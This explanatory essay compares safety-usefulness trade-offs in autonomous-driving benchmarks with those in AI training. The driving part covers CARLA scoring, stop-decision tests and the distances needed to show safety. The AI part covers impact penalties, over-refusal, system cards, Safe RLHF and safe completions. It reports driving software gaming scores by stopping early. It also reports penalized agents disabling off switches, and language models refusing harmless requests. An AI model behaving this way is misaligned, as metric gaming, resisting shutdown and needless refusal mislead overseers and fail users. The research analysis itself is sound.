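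The result can depend on how the testers define safety. In their freeway simulation, Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat any vehicle braking harder than 4 m/s² or traveling slower than 15 m/s (54 km/h) as unsafe. A car that stopped in a freeway lane would fail both this safety measure and the arrival measure.

### Comparing policies on a Pareto frontier

Every report should give both collisions and arrivals, because a vehicle can achieve an excellent figure for one by giving up the other. Testers can plot each policy as a point on a chart, with collisions on one axis and arrivals, or the time to arrive, on the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the Pareto-optimal policies together form the Pareto frontier. A policy off the frontier is a poor choice however much the designer values arrival.

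*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example. In it, a simulated car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, where it may meet another car, a pedestrian or both. It can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

The researchers trained one learner with a plain reward of 1 for completing the turn, a penalty of between 1 and 5 for a collision, and a cost of up to 0.05 per action. For another learner, they first used a model checker to calculate, for every situation and action, the highest probability of satisfying

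¬collision U goal

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the car must reach its goal without colliding first. The constrained learner could choose only actions with a probability above 0.9999.

A car that never moves violates this formula, but the constraint does not force the car to move, so the incentive to go comes from the reward. The probability is calculated as if the car will behave as well as possible after the current action. Waiting one more step can therefore pass the check every time, because the car could still complete the turn later.

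These are the results with both a car and a pedestrian, from 10,000 simulations per policy:

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Handwritten rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Constrained learner | 0% | 28.5 |

Of these four policies, only the two learners are on the frontier. Both were safer and faster than the handwritten rules, and the constrained learner was as safe as the random policy and took a third of the time. Choosing between the learners means deciding whether saving six steps is worth a collision in about one run in 100. With only a pedestrian at the junction, the constrained learner was both safer and faster, with no collisions and 17.2 steps, compared with a 0.63% collision rate and 22.7 steps for the unconstrained learner.

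The random policy is also a useful baseline. It had no collisions despite having learned nothing about driving, so the constrained learner's lack of collisions is evidence that the constraint works but little evidence about the learner. A company that tests a new planner behind an existing override should likewise expect a collision-free record to be evidence mainly for the override.

Bouton and colleagues varied the penalties to plot the trade-off between safety and speed for each kind of learner. The constrained learner reached combinations of safety and speed that the unconstrained one did not reach at any tested reward setting. Of the collision penalties they tried, 1.5 gave the safest unconstrained policy that was no slower than the random one. With a penalty of 5, the car stayed where it started. Ignoring the action cost, a penalty of 5 favours staying still only if more than one attempt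 in six ends in a collision. The trained policies collided far less often than that, so the learner probably settled on staying still early in training, when it still crashed often.

The researchers reported collision rates and trip times but no arrival rates. If a vehicle completes half its trips quickly and never completes the rest, its average time over completed trips looks excellent. If the average includes the unfinished trips, it depends on how long the tester waits before ending them. A report should therefore give the share of trips completed as well as their average time.

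A test in light traffic may not reveal excessive caution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) compared policies for driving a car across a T-junction in five scenarios. In the four with one or two other road users, all the policies took broadly similar times. In the fifth, with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, the handwritten rules took about twice as long as the learned policies. The constrained learned policy was about as fast there as the unconstrained one, and it had no collisions.

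The unit of measurement can also affect whether a planner appears safer. Sunberg and Kochenderfer drew each of their frontiers from five safety weights, with 5,000 simulations for each. For some planners, a higher weight reduced hard braking per kilometre without making the whole drive safer, probably because a more cautious planner spends longer on the road before reaching its lane and so has more chances to get into an unsafe situation. At every weight, their most cautious planner failed to reach the target lane in more than 80% of runs.

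### What driving benchmarks give a vehicle that stops

Many researchers compare driving software on the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator. Its main measure, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. A parked car completes 0% of the route and scores 0, so the driving score passes the simplest version of the do-nothing test, which checks whether software can score well by never moving.

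Until March 2025 it failed the version in which the car sets off and then stops. Each infraction multiplied the factor again, by 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so the factor shrank exponentially with distance while the completed percentage grew only in proportion. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop. If x is the share of the route completed, L its length in kilometres and I the average penalty factor per kilometre, the expected score is roughly

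score = 100 × x × I^(L × x)

This is highest after −1 / ln(I) kilometres, provided the route is longer than that. They estimated I at 0.43 for their own software, which puts the maximum at 1.18 km, and they assumed the routes were about 10.3 km long. Because 0.43 was only an estimate, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

On CARLA's validation routes, the same software scored 0.96 when it drove on and 5.10 when it stopped for good, although stopping reduced the share of the route it completed from 69% to 11%. The best entry that Zimmerlin and colleagues list for the leaderboard's secret test routes completed only 18.1% of the distance, and they infer that all the good entries stopped early, intentionally or not.

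CARLA acknowledged the problem and changed the formula. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now

P = 1 / (1 + sum of the infraction coefficients)

with a coefficient of 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it gets up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route.

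If infractions with a total coefficient of k are spread evenly over the route, a car that completes a share x of the route scores 100x / (1 + kx). This score always rises with x, so stopping early no longer improves it. CARLA's statement that the strategy "will no longer be valid" is therefore true for evenly spread infractions, but not for a route with one very difficult stretch. A car that has completed 60% without an infraction, and can finish only by hitting another vehicle, scores 60 if it stops and 100 / 1.7, or about 59, if it finishes.

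The formula's more serious fault is that it can score a collision higher than a stop. If the same obstacle is halfway along the route, a car that hits it and finishes scores 59, while one that stops scores 50. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes also scores 50, more than the 40 for a justified stop 40% of the way along the route.

| Measure | Parked throughout | Stops halfway, no infractions | Hits one vehicle and finishes |
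|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score until March 2025 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| CARLA driving score since then | 0 | 50 | 59 |
| Success rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the success rate on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one dangerous situation each. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a route counts as a success only if the vehicle reaches the destination in time without breaking a rule. A vehicle therefore can't raise its success rate by driving on through collisions or by standing still. But *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the rate ignores how severe a failure is, so a needless stop counts the same as running someone over. Bench2Drive also reports the vehicle's speed relative to nearby traffic, separately from the driving score, which makes hesitant driving easier to spot.

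Scores on short routes can greatly overstate how well a system drives. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes a system that scored 87 on Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 metres long, and 5 on CARLA's long validation routes under the new formula, where it had 1.6 collisions per kilometre. At that rate, a 150-metre route would have about 0.24 collisions on average, so most short routes would end without one. The comparison isn't exact, because the system had trained in the Bench2Drive towns but not in the long-route town.

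A single score should not replace the separate figures. Another version of the same system drove farther on the long routes and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre, but it scored 4.9 because it committed more infractions of other kinds.

### Testing whether a stop was right

None of these scores distinguishes a justified stop from a needless one, but the tests in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) do. In one test, two parked cars narrow the road in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers label a gap passable only if it is at least 2.30 metres, which leaves room for the mirrors and some clearance. The car should drive through the eight wider gaps without contact and stop at the four narrower ones.

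Seven driving systems each drove the route three times at each width. On the blocked gaps, a learned system called SimLingo never stopped, touched the parked cars in all 12 runs and had an average driving score of 52.2. The three systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6, presumably because the gap comes about 40% of the way along the route. If it had come at 80%, stopping would have scored higher than SimLingo did. Forcing a way through did not always score higher than stopping, since BridgeDrive also made contact in every run and scored only 36.1.

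Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy:

½ × (share of passable cases passed without contact + share of blocked cases in which the vehicle stops)

A vehicle that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5, so the baseline for judging a result is 0.5 rather than zero. Over all the test series that included blocked cases, the best learned system reached 0.60, only slightly better than always stopping, and a rule-based expert reached 0.74. Some systems that reliably stopped at a closed gap rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic, so a vehicle needs several such tests.

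Scenes have to be labelled as passable or blocked from measurements, not from whether a good driver got through. In a test with a vending machine protruding into the lane, the expert driver hit the machine in every run, although every version was passable. A tester who relied on the expert would have labelled every version as blocked and counted every needless stop as correct. The labels also depend on the chosen margin. One system drove three times without contact through a 2.07-metre gap labelled as blocked.

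The same team also tested a warehouse robot before and after further training. The original robot stopped at blocked gaps in one of three test series. Two retrained versions passed more gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at all. If the team had reported only clean passes, the retraining would have looked like an improvement.

Benchmarks built on recorded traffic need the same checks. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that the ones that let the software drive, such as nuPlan, test only its planning and assume privileged access to perception. If a benchmark averages progress with other terms, a parked car can get full marks on the others. For example, with equal weights for progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles, it could score two thirds of the maximum.

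### Signs of excessive caution in service

Once vehicles carry passengers, their logs can show caution that a benchmark missed. The following figures are easy to define, but a company could lower any of them without improving the vehicle.

| Sign | What it can reveal | How it could fall without an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stops per 1,000 km | The vehicle gives up or hesitates too readily | The vehicle drives on with faults |
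| Minutes of blocked traffic per 1,000 km | Stops in bad places, or slow recovery | The company counts only long stops |
| Requests for remote help per 1,000 km | Situations the software cannot resolve | The vehicle guesses when it is unsure |
| Trips refused per 1,000 requests | Caution before the trip begins | The app hides the service in bad weather |
| Rear-end collisions after braking, per million km | False alarms that surprise the driver behind | The company counts only collisions it caused legally |

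Leaving refused trips out of the arrival rate can make it look better. If a vehicle arrives on 98% of the trips it starts but refuses one request in ten, it completes only 88.2% of requested trips.

In the three-policy table, the careful policy makes about one safe stop per 1,000 km and the hasty policy about one per 4,000 km. These rates alone do not show which policy makes better decisions about when to stop. Reviewers have to watch recordings of a random sample of stops and judge whether each one was necessary, given what the vehicle could have detected at the time. If 30 of 100 sampled stops are needless, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%, which is precise enough to decide whether the software needs work.

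Regulators collect only some of this information. NHTSA's crash reports should contain the rear-end collisions, but not the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a rate. The failed stops that companies must report under the UN's draft rules are only a small part of all unplanned stops. California's future reports on fleetwide failures will help measure blocked traffic on the worst days but not on ordinary ones. Companies have refused to disclose how often their vehicles need remote help. None of the main duties in California's new law concerns refused trips.

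### How far a vehicle must drive to show that it is safe

Suppose a vehicle averages one collision per million kilometres and collisions occur independently. The probability that it drives n million kilometres without a collision is e^(−n), which falls to 5% when n is ln(20), or about 3. If a vehicle completes 3 million kilometres without a collision, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per million kilometres. For any other rate, the required distance is about three divided by the rate.

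Every collision during the test increases the distance needed to support the same claim:

| Collisions observed | Kilometres needed for a rate below one per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

A vehicle that meets the standard can still fail the test. Hasty driving has one collision per 2 million kilometres, half the permitted rate, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million kilometres without one. Careful driving, with one collision per 20 million kilometres, has an 86% chance. A company should therefore plan for a much longer test than the minimum unless its vehicle is far better than the standard.

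To support the figure for careful driving itself, a vehicle would have to cover 60 million kilometres without a collision. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day would need 200 days. If the company updates the software every month, no version covers more than 9 million kilometres, and the tester has to argue that the results of one version apply to the next. The test conditions also have to resemble those the claim covers, because a fleet that never drives in fog provides no data on its collision rate in fog.

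Simulation makes the distance easier to cover, but the same statistics apply. In the left-turn experiment by Bouton and colleagues, the constrained learner had no collisions in 10,000 runs. At 95% confidence, that supports a collision rate below 3 in 10,000, while their specification allowed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy at that limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a collision, and confirming the limit would take about 30,000 collision-free runs. Bouton and colleagues warn that more simulations might produce collisions. The test with the parked cars has a much smaller sample. If a system stops in all 12 blocked runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it stops at least 78% of the time.

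Testing arrival takes far less driving than testing safety. If a vehicle arrives on 392 of 400 trips, its true arrival rate is probably between 96% and 99%. On 20 km trips, this test covers at most 8,000 km, compared with 60 million for the safety claim. Serious faults show up even sooner. A vehicle with an arrival rate of 98% would fail three independent trips in a row only 8 times in a million, so a tester who sees this happen can be almost certain that something is wrong.

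The sample sizes differ because collisions are much rarer than failures to arrive. A carefully driven vehicle fails to arrive on about 20,000 trips in a million and collides on one. Some failures to arrive are as rare as collisions, and these are just as hard to measure. If a vehicle blocks an ambulance on one trip in a million, 400 trips will almost certainly not reveal it.

This imbalance can push a company towards riskier driving without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Suppose engineers replace careful driving with hasty driving and compare the results after 10,000 trips. They can expect about 150 more arrivals, and there is a 90% chance that they see no collision. The change has made collisions ten times as frequent, but without a collision in the results it looks like a pure improvement. Passengers also complain about every needless stop, but the added risk draws no complaints until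 a collision happens. After several such changes, each supported by good data on arrivals, the vehicle could be far more dangerous than the one that passed the original safety test.

A company can require separate safety evidence for every change meant to increase arrivals. Hard braking and near misses are much more common than collisions, so a few thousand trips may be enough to detect a rise in them. They are useful only if their rates rise and fall with the collision rate, which the company has to check against the collisions it records. Any dangerous situations that engineers stage in a simulator or on a test track should include some where stopping is the only correct action.

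## The same conflict in other AI systems

A robot can default to standing still and a chatbot to declining to answer, and both defaults look as harmless as a parked car. Designers have built inaction into the objectives of such systems. Impact penalties measure harm relative to doing nothing, and in safety training for chatbots, refusal often counts as the safe answer.

### Penalising an agent for its impact

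A reward for one task leaves out most of what people care about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to get from A to B quickly and breaks a vase on the shortest path. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. An impact penalty instead covers any change to the world relative to a baseline, usually what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

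Krakovna and colleagues measure how many situations the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the robot could still pursue a set of other goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the highest discounted return the robot could still achieve after action a. The penalty is

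penalty(a) = sum over all goals of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

and the robot trains on

task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

where the scale is the sum of Qᵢ(nothing) over all goals, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The other goals need not be sensible ones. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small grid worlds five were enough, probably because breaking something interferes with many goals at once.

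If the robot does nothing, the two Q values are equal and the penalty is zero for any λ. Doing nothing therefore gets a perfect score on impact, as it does on collisions, and a large λ makes it the best policy overall. In most of Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run. The robot can then pursue none of its other goals, so the penalty equals the scale and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ in total. That is 0.33 points at their default λ of 0.67, but −0.5 at a λ of 1.5, which is worse than the 0 points for doing nothing. In their tests, the robot never finished its task when λ was above 1.

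This threshold is so low only because the run ends on arrival, whereas a real taxi can pick up its next passenger. But every trip still uses energy and wears the tyres. If the penalties for a whole trip add up to 2% of the scale, parking scores higher than a 1-point arrival once λ exceeds 50.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful, so that the robot errs towards inaction while the designer looks for a suitable value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the system is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Like a limit on average risk, this guarantee does not rule out a serious mistake on a particular day.

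### Doing nothing in a moving car

The simplest baseline for measuring impact is the state of the world when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The robot only had to reach a goal, but under two of the three impact measures it also took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

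A second baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. In another test, the robot earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. Under most versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot. A taxi with this baseline could likewise have a reason to drive its passenger back home after delivering them and collecting the reward.

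The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the situation the robot has already reached. The robot is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. With this baseline, the robot neither took the sushi nor put the vase back. These results show what the penalty can achieve with the right weight, which Krakovna and colleagues chose separately for each test, using a score of the designer's true preferences that the robot never received. Designers rarely have such a score outside a simulator.

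One step is also too short to capture delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still intact when the comparison takes place. The remedy is to simulate what would happen with and without the robot's latest action if it did nothing afterwards.

The stepwise baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as being switched off for one time step, and they point out that a car on a winding road would crash as a result. The penalty then excludes any harm smaller than a crash, such as coffee spilled in the car.

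Suppose one step without steering puts the car off the road. For each action, the next table gives an invented figure for how well the car could pursue its other goals afterward, and the unscaled penalty under three versions of the stepwise rule.

| Action | Ability to pursue other goals | Penalty for losses, compared with doing nothing | Penalty for any change, compared with doing nothing | Penalty for losses, compared with following the road |
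|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer smoothly | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Steer and spill the coffee | 90 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Do nothing and crash | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A penalty for losses alone cannot distinguish the three actions. Turner and colleagues' penalty, which counts any change, ranks them in the wrong order. With λ at 0.67 and a scale of 10, steering smoothly through one bend incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 90 / 10, or about 6 points. Arrival earns only 1 point, so the car would score highest by crashing.

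Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in what a robot can achieve, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off switch. A robot that is about to be shut down can achieve more if it disables the switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the never-acted baseline, robots penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and those penalized for any change left it alone.

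Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define without reference to the task. The choice of baseline also affects which behaviour a large λ favours. If following the road carries no penalty, a large λ favours driving on even when a sensor has failed. With a controlled stop in the emergency lane as the baseline, a large λ makes the car stop and stay there.

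### Measuring wrongful refusals

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, but then it would help no one. Even models that answer most requests refuse some harmless ones, a behavior researchers call over-refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which a model may refuse because it contains the word "kill", even though the question is about a video game.

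Two sets of test prompts from 2024 are now standard. XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds longer conversations, including a language lesson in which the model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one.

A test with only harmless prompts would reward a model for answering everything. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore measured both how often models refuse harmless prompts and how often they answer harmful ones. It tested 21 models that anyone can download and used two of them as judges. The table below shows some of the results on OR-Bench, with a row added for a model that refuses everything.

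| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 5.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 4.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.5% |

The last column is the counterpart of the decision accuracy that Bulat and colleagues proposed for driving, but given as an error rate. A system that always refuses gets 50%, as does a vehicle that always stops.

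In this test, refusing everything is not Pareto-optimal, because Falcon gave no harmful answers either and refused less than a tenth of the harmless prompts. Parking, by contrast, was Pareto-optimal in the three-policy table because driving always carries some risk. With enough harmful prompts, Falcon would probably give a harmful answer too, and refusing everything would then be Pareto-optimal.

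Across the 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and Airavata is an example. But this result comes from comparing models from different developers, so it does not show that one developer can reduce either error without increasing the other. Most of the models are also small and no longer new, and the rates of harmful answers depended considerably on which judge rated the answers.

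### Results for current models

For the newest commercial models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. They show that fewer refusals of harmless requests can still come with more harmful answers among one company's models. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.06% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it handled only 97.84% of harmful requests safely, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

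Which of the two is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad a harmful answer is. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million requests Mythos Preview would refuse about 6,500 fewer harmless ones and give about 14 more harmful answers. It would be the better of the two unless one harmful answer is worse than about 450 wrongful refusals. The 450 corresponds to C, the number of arrivals that one collision cancels out. This is only an illustration, because test prompts are harder than everyday requests.

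An earlier change had the opposite effect. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of harmful requests safely but refused 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 handled 98.76% of harmful requests safely, although the two tests may not be identical.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar tradeoff for Claude Sonnet 5. In tests of Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and a high rate of harmless responses.

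OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as both safer with harmful requests and more helpful with legitimate ones than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI built its tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. The company also warns against comparing scores between system cards, since its policies, graders and data change. Comparing scores between companies is even less reliable.

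Some refusals come from a separate classifier that blocks suspicious uses of a model, much as a safety override blocks a car's unverified actions. In September, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The company accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses, though fewer than they did when Fable 5 came out.

### Safe RLHF and its limit on harm

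Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People have to weigh both helpfulness and harm in a single preference, and the two can conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is both the most helpful and the most harmful.

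Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The language model's objective was the

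highest average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ −m

where m is a safety margin. The training used the Lagrangian method to adjust the weight on harm.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Between rounds, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. As with the simulated cars that crashed less often and arrived more often, a poor starting point left room to improve both safety and helpfulness.

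They also tried seven fixed weights on harm between 0.01 and 100. The two lowest and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the middle two still did worse than the adjustable weight. This is stronger evidence for a limit than Li and Okhrin's driving experiment, which compared the limit with only one penalty. But GPT-4, another language model, judged the comparison, and all the results come from one small model answering questions without follow-ups.

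Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but that is hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average cost instead. Like a fleet's average risk, this average can hide serious harm. If 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five very harmful answers have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets any margin up to 0.45.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model keeps to the limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty, so the designer again has to get its size right. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the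 model writes its answer. This should make the balance easier to change, because the developer does not have to retrain the model.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models, including o3, learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this decision can change with the wording. When asked for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 fully answered one version of the request but refused another that asked for the same information and sounded more suspicious.

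Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, each answer receives

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has a safety score of 0, and a minor one falls in between. An answer can earn its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, five answers to a risky request might compare like this:

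| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula scores a bare refusal near zero, so a model no longer does well by refusing everything. But the same formula would be a poor objective for a car. A collision-free arrival would score 1, while a safe stop and a collision would both score 0. The average score would be the probability of a collision-free arrival, which would favor hasty driving over safe stops.

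The formula works better for a language model because the model can usually write something both safe and useful. If the general overview scores 0.7, full instructions are worth attempting only if they have more than a 70% chance of being judged completely safe. If the best safe answer scores only 0.1, a chance of just over 10% is enough. The formula therefore protects least on requests where the model can offer little except a refusal.

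Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2 points.

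People who had not read OpenAI's policy also judged answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

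The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which also chose the prompts.

More recent methods change how a trained model responds. *Please refuse to answer me!* adjusts each word choice to make wrongful refusals less likely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This helps a user whose request is dangerous, but a user whose harmless request is refused still does not get the answer.

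### What a refusal leaves behind

Refusing and parking the car both score perfectly if the designer counts only harm, so in both cases the designer has to give the useful action a value of its own. However, the two defaults have very different consequences.

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user is back where they started, and the refusal doesn't obstruct anyone else. A refusal also doesn't usually become more dangerous with time, as a stop beside traffic does. A chatbot can therefore refuse when in doubt more readily than a car should stop, especially if it also suggests where else to find help.

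Wrongly refused users can also reword their request and try again. If half of them succeed, a refusal rate of 0.71% is effectively about 0.36%. But people with harmful aims can keep rewording their requests too, whereas a car on a motorway rarely meets anyone who keeps trying to make it crash. If each attempt has an independent 0.16% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. OpenAI's tests of Astra against persistent attackers therefore count a success only if the model resists every attempt.

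The difference shrinks when a language model acts as an agent that edits files, sends messages or makes payments. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, neither the old system nor the new one may work. The agent's designer then has the same problem as the designer of an autonomous vehicle, and has to plan how the agent can finish or undo the current step before it stops.
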